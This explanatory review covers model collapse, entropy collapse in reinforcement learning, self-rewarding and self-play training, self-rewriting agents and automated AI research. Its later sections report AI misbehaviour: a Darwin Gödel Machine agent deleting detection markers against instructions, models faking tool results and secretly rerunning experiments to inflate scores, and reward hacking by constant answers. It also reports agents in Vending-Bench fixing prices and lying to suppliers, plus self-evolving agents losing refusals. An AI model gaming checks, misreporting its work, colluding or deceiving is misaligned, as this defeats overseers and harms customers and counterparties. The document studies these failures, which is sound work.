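Shumailov and colleagues brought the problem to wide attention in *Nature* in 2024. As *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises their work, indiscriminate training on model-made content caused "irreversible defects": rare events disappeared and the models' behaviour narrowed. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied, also in 2024, that the damage depends on replacing the old data in each round. If developers keep the original data and add each round's output to it, the error stays bounded.

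The bell curve shows why keeping the old numbers limits the loss of variance. The variance lost in a round equals, on average, the square of the distance the mean moves. When *n* new numbers replace the old ones, the loss is 1/n of the current variance. When each round adds *n* numbers to a growing pool, those added in round *t* make up only 1/t of the pool and move its mean only 1/t as far, so the loss is 1/(n × t²) of the current variance. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, so with n = 100 the expected variance stays above 98% of the original, however many rounds there are.

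Because a growing pool gets expensive, developers might instead mix a fixed share of fresh real data into each round. This works surprisingly well for the bell curve, where the expected variance settles at about 95% of the original if ten of every 100 numbers are fresh, and at about 66% if only one is.

Results for real models are less encouraging. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) reports that small fixed proportions of real data don't stop collapse, and argues that developers need more human data than earlier work implied. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that diffusion models, the type behind many image generators, remained stable when 90% of the data in each training round was fresh.

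The bell curve example is probably too optimistic because its real data have exactly the shape the model assumes, so the only errors come from random sampling. Real models also make systematic errors. If each round adds the same distortion *d*, and a share *f* of the data is fresh, the total distortion settles at d/f. With 10% fresh data, the total is ten times the distortion of a single round, and with 90% it is only 1.1 times. Accumulating data prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions, as *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes.

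Some of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) notes that Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in use. Under some of them, a collapsing model gets worse until it is useless. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) only requires the model to do much worse than it would have with the same amount of natural data. *Context Collapse* describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training data grow. That would be a problem for developers, but a model that has stopped improving hasn't necessarily got worse.

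### What ten generations of text lose

Guo and colleagues tested two open models from 2023, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, in the worst case, where no fresh data enter the loop. In each of ten generations, the current model wrote 50,000 passages, which the researchers used to train a new copy of the original model. Only this text passed from one generation to the next, so it must have caused the decline.

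As with the bell curve, rare forms disappeared first. The researchers sorted 50 sentence constructions by how common they were. After ten generations of LLaMA-2, the rarest quarter had kept 32% of its variety, compared with 88% for the most common quarter. Rhetorical questions and sentences like "It was Anna who left" disappeared early, while plain statements survived. Irregular verb forms declined by 43%. "Wrung" had become "wringed" by the third generation, but "went", which is much more common, mostly lasted to the end.

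The text became more systematic at first, then less systematic. Guo and colleagues scored how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. The score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. A second chain, which began with artificially regular text, started at 0.52 and ended at 0.33.

The researchers took the similar final scores as evidence that the chains converge on the same state wherever they start, which would make that state an attractor. But they tested only two starting points, and the first chain's score was still falling, from 0.38 to 0.31 over the last three generations. The chains may only have been passing through similar values on the way down.

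The evidence about filtering is stronger. Training on a random 70% of the passages made no real difference, with a final score of 0.33. Training on the best 70% left the score at 0.48, higher than at the start. A larger model chose these passages by testing whether it could answer questions about them, whether they contradicted themselves and whether a summary preserved their meaning. The filter therefore brought in information from outside the loop, even though it added no text. It slowed the other losses but didn't stop them, and irregular verbs still declined by 15%.

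### When practice narrows a model

Reinforcement learning is also a data loop, because the model learns from its own attempts. For mathematics and code, the model typically writes several answers to a problem and a verifier marks each one right or wrong. Training then makes the answers marked right more likely. The verifier keeps most wrong answers from being reinforced, but the model's answers can still lose their variety.

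Researchers measure that variety with entropy. If *p* is the probability of each possible next token, then

H = −Σ p ln p

Entropy is 2.3 when ten tokens are equally likely, about 0.06 when one of two possible tokens has a 99% chance, and zero when only one token is possible. Entropy collapse means that entropy falls towards zero before the model has learned as much as it could.

A model trained on its own output can stop learning under GRPO, a common training method that compares each answer's score with the average for its group. If all the answers in a group of eight are wrong, or all are right, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from them. That happens in less than 1% of groups when the model succeeds half the time, but in 92% when it succeeds 1% of the time. A model that keeps trying the same failing approach therefore gets almost no signal to change it.

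Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that one formula related entropy to performance *R* across their training runs:

R = −a × e^H + b

The constants *a* and *b* come from fitting the curve. As entropy falls to zero, performance approaches a ceiling of *b* − *a*. With *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.7, for example, performance is 37% when *H* = 0.5 and can't rise above 50%. According to a reader's summary, *The Entropy Mechanism* tested 11 models, which lost 73% of their entropy and made 76% of their gains in the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training.

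Entropy falls because most of the answers that earn rewards were already likely. Suppose a model picks option A 90% of the time and B 10%. If rewards raise A's share to 95%, entropy falls from 0.33 to 0.20. If they raise B's share to 20%, entropy rises to 0.50, but this happens less often because the model rarely picks B and so is rarely rewarded for it.

Cui and colleagues developed two methods, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, which restrict the updates that narrow a model's outputs most. According to the methods' documentation page, verl's *Recipe* (2025), KL-Cov raised the average score on seven maths benchmarks from 38.6% to 40.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8% to 52.2% for a 32-billion-parameter model.

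### Too little entropy or too much

Later experiments found that a model can improve without losing entropy. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used a bonus to hold a model's entropy near its starting level. The model's score on the 2024 AIME problems kept rising and ended higher than without the bonus.

Low entropy isn't always harmful either. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) compared six training methods on two sizes of model and found that the methods' ranking by entropy did not match their ranking by accuracy. One method drove entropy almost to zero a quarter of the way through training, yet the larger model trained with it still solved 71% of the problems in the MATH500 benchmark. Entropy was also higher in failed answers than in successful ones, so training may remove some confusion along with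 the variety. But every trained model for which they could report a result used a narrower range of correct solution methods than before training.

Longer runs can also fail from too much entropy instead of too little. In *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026), ordinary GRPO levelled off after 100,000 training samples as its entropy fell close to zero. Clip-Cov kept improving for longer, but its performance dropped after 300,000 samples when entropy rose sharply.

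Yu and colleagues saw an even sharper failure: the MATH500 accuracy of a model trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps. Its responses grew until they hit the length limit, and hardly any contained a final answer. Because almost every attempt failed, there was nothing to reward, and the model did not recover. This was a single run, but *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026) also finds that a sharp rise in entropy consistently accompanies collapse across several models and datasets.

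A model tends to stop improving when its entropy is too low, and it can lose what it has learned when entropy is too high. Holding entropy at a target avoids both problems. The method in *STARE* (2026) kept entropy near 0.3, and accuracy was still improving at step 5,000. In the comparison run, entropy fell almost to zero within 1,000 steps.

### Models that mark their own work

A verifier usually needs problems with known answers. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tried to train a model without known answers. They had Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer each maths problem 32 times, treated the most common answer as correct, and rewarded the model for every answer that matched it.

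Training a model on the majority of its own answers can work because a majority is often more reliable than a single answer. Suppose a model gives either the right answer or one particular wrong answer. If each attempt has a 60% chance of being right, the majority of 31 attempts will be right about 87% of the time. But if each attempt has only a 40% chance, the majority will be wrong about 87% of the time, and training will reinforce the mistake.

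On two sets of problems, the self-marked model improved about as much as one trained with the true answers. On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, it peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at roughly double its original test score and about 75% of what training with the true answers eventually achieved. Its accuracy then collapsed, and by step 1,200 it was answering "1" to every problem, alongside a jumble of unrelated words.

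This is reward hacking, since a model that gives the same answer to everything always matches its own majority vote. The model may still be able to solve the problems. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a smaller model, also trained by majority vote, that correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar and then gave 0 as its final answer. By that point it was also giving 0 on an unrelated physics problem.

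*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found the same rise and fall with every self-made reward tested, including rewards for being confident. The timing depended more on the original model than on the details of the method. Models did better when they were confident mainly in correct answers.

Shafayat and colleagues saw no collapse in accuracy when they trained on a smaller set, the 30 problems of AIME 2024. They suggest that the model soon gives the same answer every time it attempts a given problem, after which every attempt earns the same reward and training has no further effect. A large set keeps supplying problems on which the model's answers still vary, until giving the same answer to every problem becomes the easiest way to earn the reward.

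They also found three ways to prevent or delay the collapse on DAPO:

- They could stop training at the peak, which they located using true answers for just 1% of the problems.
- They could train on only the easiest third of the problems, where the majority is more often right.
- They could collect the majority answers from the original model once and never update them.

The fixed answers in the last remedy include all of the original model's mistakes, but they don't change as the model changes, so the model no longer gains by answering "1" to everything.

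*Co-rewarding* (2025) instead compares a model's answers across reworded versions of the same question. This kept training stable for three Qwen models whose accuracy fell sharply with ordinary majority voting. Rewording the question makes accidental agreement less likely, but a model that always answered "1" would still agree with itself.

### Models that set their own problems

In self-play, a model also writes the problems. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, had Qwen3-4B write short Python programs and predict what they would print. A filter admitted a program to the training set only if it ran and printed the same thing twice. The researchers switched the filter on and off and measured the model's accuracy, which was about 14% before training:

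| The model's predictions earned rewards for | Filter on | Filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the program's real output | 71% | 0.2–0.6% |
| Agreeing with each other | 67% | 0.2–0.7% |

Without the filter, training became useless even when the reward came from the program's real output, because many programs had no single correct output. In a simpler language where every program has exactly one output, models trained with that reward didn't collapse without the filter.

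Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict filter is enough to keep self-play stable, whatever the reward. This is hard to reconcile with the maths experiments, where the model that marked its own answers collapsed even though the problems had definite answers. Training length may explain the difference. The maths model collapsed only after peaking at 400 to 600 steps, and Pu and colleagues trained for at most 700, so their result shows only that a filter can prevent an early collapse.

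A leaky filter can do damage that is hard to detect. When the filter let through 5% of the bad programs, the gap between the marks the model gave itself and its real accuracy in training grew from 0.16 to 0.44, while its test accuracy barely changed. At 40%, the model's accuracy at predicting output was almost zero, but its average over a wider set of tests was still slightly above where it had started. Learning eventually stalled with the strict filter too, and by late in training fewer than 1% of new programs entered the training set. A slightly looser filter didn't help, because too few new programs were at the right difficulty.

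Even a perfect verifier can't ensure that practice problems are worth solving. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026), one model wrote practice problems to help another prove 3,323 target theorems in Lean, the proof checker. This first model was rewarded for hard but solvable problems. Over nearly 200 rounds, it drifted towards long, contrived statements, more than 80% of which offered alternatives joined by "or". The proofs Lean accepted were all valid, but the practice no longer helped with the targets.

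The researchers prevented this by having a third model score each problem for clarity and relevance. This model stayed fixed during self-play, and people wrote its instructions after reading earlier problems and noting their flaws. After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter prover had solved more of the targets than a 671-billion-parameter model did with four attempts at each. The comparison favours the smaller model because it had generated about 1,900 proofs per target during training, including its attempts at practice problems.

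Problems can also become repetitive while their wording stays varied, which Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, calls curriculum collapse. Mishra's method sorts problems into 128 groups by meaning and multiplies the reward for a new problem by

1 + 5 × e^(−v)

where *v* is how often the model has recently written problems in that group, relative to the average group. A problem from an average group earns 2.8 times the basic reward, and one from an unvisited group earns six times. The resulting solver scored about four percentage points higher than R-Zero, an earlier self-play system, on problems from the AMC, another American maths contest. The groups come from about 12,500 existing maths problems, so here too some of the variety comes from outside the loop.

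### What keeps a loop stable

Fresh data help only if they carry information that the model lacks. The self-marked model had thousands of new problems but no new answers, and the steady supply of problems seems to have pushed it towards collapse. The filter in the language experiment, by contrast, added information in the form of judgements about the text, without adding any text.

A verifier supplies that kind of information for answers, but something else must keep the problems useful. Both are harder to provide outside mathematics and code. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) points out that a model tends to write clean, familiar tasks when nothing external can judge their difficulty, and to neglect rare but demanding ones, such as those involving subtle metaphors.

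Developers can also limit how much a model changes in each round, commonly by penalising it for differing from a reference copy of itself. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) kept a long training run going by periodically replacing that copy with a more recent version, so that the model could keep learning without changing too much at once. But such a limit slows learning without changing its direction. Shafayat and colleagues and Pu and colleagues both used this kind of penalty, and their models still collapsed when the reward or the data were bad.

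Slower change gives developers more time to notice a problem and return to a saved version. *Long-MDR* (2026) returns to one automatically when entropy keeps falling and the reward has stopped rising. That rule would have missed the collapse on DAPO, where the reward jumped and the output became more random, but testing the model on a few hundred problems with known correct answers would have revealed it.

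## Do agents that rewrite themselves keep improving?

An agent can improve without changes to its model's weights by editing its own prompts, tools, memory or code. A test scores each edited version, and whichever version scores higher makes the next edit. The fixed weights limit how much the agent can improve this way.

In the 2000s the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Nobody can prove that a rewrite will help a realistic agent. A new testing tool, for instance, might help one model but hinder another. Practical systems try the change and measure the result, so the quality of the measurement limits how well they can improve.

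### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a loop of this kind and ran it for 80 rounds. It started from one simple coding agent, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
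2. A fixed procedure turns the logs of the parent's test run into a proposal for one new feature.
3. The parent writes that feature into a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts a few benchmark tasks, and more if it does well. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real issues from Python projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The evolved agents could view particular lines of a file and replace an exact piece of text. They also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best one.

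The researchers compared this with two simpler loops. In one, the original agent made every modification, so improvements in later agents didn't improve the agent making the changes. Its gains came early and tapered off quickly. The other had no archive and always modified the latest working version, so one poor change made later progress harder. The archive avoids this problem. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, from rounds 4 and 56, scored worse than their parents, and a loop that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

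Some of the measured gain was luck. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The starting agent scored about 14% on both, so the 50 tasks weren't easier, and the gain was about 30% smaller on the full benchmark. Picking the highest of many noisy scores inflates the result. If 80 agents each had a 30% chance of solving each of 50 tasks, the best of them would score about 46% on average. A rising best score during the search is therefore weak evidence of improvement until someone retests the best agent on other tasks.

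The improvements also carried over to other models. The share of SWE-bench tasks solved rose from 19.0% with the starting agent to 59.5% with the evolved one when both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and from 23.0% to 33.0% when both used o3-mini. The agent evolved on SWE-bench also doubled the starting score on Polyglot, but the one evolved on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%. These are all old models with a very basic harness, and the same loop would probably improve a current coding agent less.

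### A perfect score from a deleted marker

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues ran the loop for 150 rounds to stop Claude 3.5 Sonnet from making up tool results, but the loop raised its score by defeating the measure. When its context got very long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text without using the tool. In one case it reported that six tests had passed, though it had run none.

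To detect imitated tool calls, the harness added special markers to its record of every real call. If a marker appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a call. An agent earned one point if the model imitated no calls. Only then could it earn a second point, for using tools every time it called the model. Its score was the average over three tasks.

Agent 96 scored 1.67 without cheating. Its ancestors had tried various remedies, such as deleting invented tool results from the output. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications to the starting agent. Against explicit instructions, it had removed the markers that the detector relied on, so the detector found nothing even though the model still imitated tool calls.

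The researchers had hidden the detection code from the agents, and they saw this kind of cheating more often when the code was visible. Such a cheat is hard to eliminate because high-scoring agents are more likely to become parents. Without intervention, agent 114 would have been a likely parent for agents in later rounds.

### Editing the editor

The Darwin Gödel Machine can't change the procedure that proposes new features. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes that restriction by putting the part that does the task and the part that makes modifications into one program that the agent can edit in full.

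On the Polyglot coding benchmark, hyperagents gained about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine. If editing their own improvement procedure made gains compound strongly, hyperagents might have gained more, although the older system had the advantage of being designed for coding. Hyperagents did much better at reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, where the older system did poorly unless people customised it.

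The modifying part also made general improvements to itself, adding a lasting memory and a way to track performance. When the researchers moved evolved hyperagents to a new job, grading solutions to olympiad maths problems, nearly all the benefit came from the modifying part. This is stronger evidence than the original coding results that an agent can get better at improving itself, because in coding, skill at the task and skill at self-editing are much the same. But the model, the tests and the main rule for choosing parents stayed fixed, and the researchers write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

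Ren and colleagues describe two other successors that change different parts of the loop. The Huxley–Gödel Machine guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, and Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools during a task.

### Losing what the score leaves out

A loop that selects for coding ability has no reason to preserve anything else. *Your Agent May Misevolve* measured how agents responded to requests for harmful code, before and after they had changed themselves to get better at ordinary programming:

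| What changed | Rounds | Requests refused | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory (Qwen3-Coder-480B) | 3 | 99.4% → 54.4% | 0.6% → 20.6% |
| Workflow (Qwen2.5-72B) | 20 | 36.3% → 5.6% | 54.4% → 83.1% |

The memory agent had worked on software issues, summarised the strategies that helped, and read those summaries before receiving the harmful requests. Telling it to treat its memories as references instead of rules brought its refusal rate back up to 66.9%. The agent it was compared with had no memory, so the comparison can't show whether the strategies themselves weakened the refusals or whether any long text about getting code written would have done so.

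The loop had settled on a seemingly harmless change to the workflow, generating three answers and then combining them, which helps with programming problems. But when the request was harmful, the final step tended to pick the most detailed answer. In one case it picked working code for contacting an attacker's server over a version that only printed text.

In 25 pairs of tasks, agents could build a tool for a harmless task and then reuse it where security mattered. Across eight models, they acted unsafely on the second task 65.5% of the time on average. These results don't show a decline, because there was no earlier measurement to compare them with, and the same agents might have written equally unsafe code from scratch.

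Memory can also change an agent's behaviour suddenly. In a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service, an agent behaved safely until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It concluded that refunds lead to high ratings, and its safety score collapsed at round 60. But when a model trained on its own output, safety declined gradually over 200 steps. An average rate of decay would therefore poorly predict the behaviour of an agent with a memory, because a single rewarded mistake can change it abruptly. The sudden collapse comes from one simulation, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier.

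### How few generations anyone has watched

In *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents*, a survey of agents that work with images, screens and robots, Jiang (2026) describes the underlying weakness: the agent gets better at whatever its feedback rewards, which may differ from what the task was meant to achieve. The gap can widen when the feedback comes from the agent's own model. Models reportedly rate their own writing more favourably, and Jiang thinks that feedback from even a frozen copy of the original agent could pass this bias on to its descendants.

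A loop can also stall, as GRPO training does, when its tasks are too easy or too hard to teach it anything. For a task that an agent either passes or fails, Jiang measures the information in its attempts by

p × (1 − p)

where *p* is the agent's success rate. The result is 0.25 at a success rate of 50% and about 0.01 at 1% or 99%.

Jiang adds that researchers lack the measurements to show that gains come from self-evolution. A system that tries 80 versions of an agent uses far more computing power than one that tries a single version. To isolate the effect of self-evolution, researchers would have to compare it with an ordinary search given the same computing budget, much as the Darwin Gödel Machine was compared with simpler loops.

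Most of the loops described here were also short. The memory agent changed itself three times and the workflow 20 times. The Darwin Gödel Machine ran for 80 rounds, but each round added one agent to a branching family tree, so fewer than 80 generations separate the first agent from the best one. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would keep improving. Claims about decay over thousands of generations are therefore mostly inferences from short loops.

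### Can agents do the research themselves?

A better harness can improve a fixed model's performance only up to a point, so a system that kept improving would eventually have to research better ways to train models. Two studies from October 2026 tested parts of this work and got very different results.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training technique that matched one from a recent paper they hadn't seen. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of GPU time. Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human technique's gain, or 15% after allowing for how much it slowed training. It also seems to have been copied from earlier methods. Fable 5's technique produced no real improvement.

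Both models then made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the highest scores. Selecting lucky results also inflated the Polyglot score, but here the transcripts show that the models knew what they were doing. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol didn't mention its reruns in its write-up. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably seen the paper in training, yet they still didn't match the original method. The models therefore had trouble carrying out an idea as well as coming up with one. The test covered only one technique, so the percentages are weak evidence about other kinds of research.

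*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested a narrower skill, choosing which experiments to run and interpreting the results. Models did this on eight AI research tasks while a fixed coding agent did the programming. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the paper compared each model with the best expert on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert (error range 1.15 to 4.37), equivalent to reaching the expert's final result after 17 hours instead of 40. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

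This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of the final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Progress on a task usually slows late in a run, so a slightly better researcher can reach a rival's final score many hours sooner than the rival did. A large time saving may therefore come with only a modest improvement in the final results.

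The models also had a scoring function to work towards. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld it on four tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the expert's to 0.54. The drop isn't statistically significant with so few tasks, and 0.54 probably understates how the model compares, because the experts had kept the scoring function. None of the 540 final submissions the researchers labelled contained a newly invented method. The experts' submissions didn't either, which suggests that these tasks reward good combinations of known ideas.

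The two studies are compatible, because current models can search efficiently when a reliable score shows which experiment worked but do much worse when they have to find a new method. The models share a weakness in checking whether an improvement is due to chance. The strongest experts in TasteVal first measured how much results varied by chance and then ignored improvements smaller than that, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

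### Runaway gain, plateau or decay

A simple calculation shows how much depends on whether improvements make further improvements easier. Suppose that the first round gains *g*, and that each later round gains *r* times as much as the one before. If *r* is below 1, the total gain approaches

g / (1 − r)

If each improvement is half the size of the one before (*r* = 0.5), the total gain never exceeds twice the first improvement. At *r* = 0.9, the limit is ten times the first improvement. If *r* stays at 1 or above, the total gain has no limit.

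Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, including Daniel Kokotajlo, take the possibility of runaway gain seriously. Their model allows for a period in which better research judgement alone makes each doubling of research speed come faster than the last. When Jaffe and Sherburn added the trend they had measured to this model and kept Kokotajlo's other assumptions, the probability of such a period rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the trend continues, that it holds for research at far larger scale, and that skill at choosing which problems to work on, which they didn't measure, improves just as fast.

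They also applied their trend to an economic model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues. When research was fully automated, progress sustained itself across most of the range that Cunningham's team considers plausible for a key parameter, the return to better researchers. When a third of spending still went to human researchers, progress sustained itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of the budget.

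Runaway gain also needs a verifier that can tell better research from worse well beyond the present level, including which questions are worth asking. Models are still weak at this. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether they could pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers' estimated agreement with each other was 77%, so even human judgement would be a noisy guide to improvement.

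Self-improvement loops may plateau because they use up the easy improvements first. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, distinguish deeper from shallower improvements in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. One of the deeper ones, a training method called Muon, came from original human research and cut training time by 21%. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that success on narrow tasks with easily checked answers is limited evidence about research in general. On this view, a loop can level off even if its verifier is sound, because the verifier can reward only a narrow range of improvements and the loop eventually finds them.

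A self-rewriting agent decays only if its verifier fails to detect some kinds of damage. Zhang and colleagues warn that a loop could amplify misalignment over generations if its benchmark leaves out safety, and *Your Agent May Misevolve* provides the main evidence that something like this can happen. Suppose that a loop's measured gains are 5 points, then 2.5, then 1.25 and so on, but each change also does 0.5 points of damage that the test doesn't detect. True quality peaks after four rounds, at about 7.4 points above the start. After 20 rounds the damage has cancelled the whole gain, although the test score has never fallen. Everything the benchmark doesn't measure can therefore be getting worse while the score levels off. A loop that keeps accepting tiny improvements is especially at risk, because the undetected damage from each change doesn't shrink along with its benefit.

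## Does degeneration make agents more dangerous or less?

Degeneration could make agents dangerous, for example when a self-improving loop does damage that its tests don't detect. But it also makes agents less competent, and one that gives up running a vending machine after three months is unlikely to carry out a complicated crime.

On one view, incoherence makes agents less dangerous, because a harmful plan is a long task like any other and the formula r^H applies to it too. If 0.5% of an agent's steps do lasting damage to its plan, the plan has about an 8% chance of surviving 500 steps. A classic worry in AI safety is an AI that competently pursues a goal its makers never intended, and doing that for months would take far more steps.

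On the other view, degeneration is itself the danger, because an agent can do harm without a long plan, for example by deleting a customer database in one step. If one step in 100,000 is destructive and a company's agents take a million steps a day, the company will have about ten such accidents a day. Degeneration can also weaken an agent's restraint, as when agents deleted emails after a summary left out the instruction to wait.

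Both views can be right, since degeneration could make long harmful plans rarer and short accidents more common. Which effect matters more depends on whether agents' failures are mostly consistent or mostly random, and on whether degeneration still disrupts long plans in the best models.

### Consistent errors and random ones

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, tried to measure which kind of failure dominates. They gave a model the same task many times and split its average error into two parts:

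error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. The researchers call the share of total error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

Suppose the right price for a mug is £10, and three agents each set the price many times:

| Prices the agent sets | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
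|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always £13 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| £7 or £13, equally often | 0 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| £10 or £14, equally often | 4 | 4 | 8 | 50% |

The first agent acts as if it had the wrong goal, and the second as if it were careless. Averaging four of the third agent's prices would cut the variance from 4 to 1 but leave the bias unchanged.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on exam questions, software issues and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Errors were more random on tasks where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Those tasks also tend to be harder, so the researchers compared attempts at the same task. On science questions and software issues, the longer half of the attempts had much higher error-incoherence than the shorter half, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

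Longer reasoning may accompany random errors without causing them, because a model that happens to be unsure on one attempt will probably reason for longer and also answer less predictably. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget on the science questions, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If longer reasoning itself made errors random, error-incoherence should have risen.

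Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate than smaller ones, and their errors on easy questions were less random. On the hardest questions, errors became slightly more random as models got larger, but that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

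Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

### Why random failures can still be deliberate

Error-incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance, so it can rise while random errors become less common. If a smaller model has a bias² of 6 and a variance of 4, and a larger one has 2 and 3, error-incoherence rises from 40% to 60% even though variance falls by a quarter and total error halves. The results for larger models are therefore not evidence that those models will cause more accidents on a given task.

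A more serious problem is that the measure compares separate attempts, so it can't show whether any one attempt makes sense. Suppose an agent carries out a careful fraud in 5 of every 100 runs and works honestly in the rest. If fraud counts as 1 and honest work as 0, bias² is 0.0025 and variance is 0.0475, which makes the error 95% incoherent. In general, if an agent does harm in a share *p* of its runs at one task,

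error-incoherence = 1 − p

Rare harm therefore always looks random by this measure, however well the agent plans it. An agent that runs a million times a year would commit 50,000 of these frauds, and the other 950,000 honest runs wouldn't reduce the harm to the victims.

The researchers also acknowledge an important limit of the paper. They tested the models on tasks with clear right answers, and they didn't think training had rewarded the wrong thing to any meaningful degree. Where training does reward the wrong thing, they expect consistent error to dominate as models improve, because it doesn't shrink as the other kinds of error do.

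The study does give the accident view some support. When the researchers averaged several answers from o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers. An agent usually can't average its actions this way, because an action such as deleting a database takes effect the first time.

### Profitable and dishonest

Vending-Bench has agents run a vending machine business and counts only money, so it shows what can happen when a score leaves something out. In its competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, agents run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay each other. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reported that in a game on 24 July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with about $3,200.

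The agents fixed prices. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes how Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 for drinks that cost the agents $1.50 a bottle. Once the others had agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation but declined to report it. When Opus 5 then matched the $2.14 price, Sol complained to the game's "management" and demanded a penalty. The management gave its standard reply, that it might or might not act, and never acted.

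Nothing in this exchange looks like a breakdown. Each move follows from the one before, and undercutting a cartel by one cent is an effective way to take its customers. Andon Labs reports that Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games, so the collusion wasn't a single lapse.

An earlier model, Claude Fable 5, fixed prices in Andon Labs' June tests despite calling the practice "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the same run, it considered presenting price-fixing as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, but even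 after allowing for that, Andon Labs found that its rate of emails about coordination was more than double that of Opus 4.8.

Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so. The company speculates that the model is more likely to avoid misconduct that is easy to detect than misconduct that does serious harm, but warns against reading too much into one evaluation.

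Some of the lies require an agent to keep track of the truth. Opus 5.5 took the prices it had paid, cut each by about a fifth, and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower amounts. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context at the time or its reasoning shows it made the number up. Ordinary memory failures therefore can't explain these cases.

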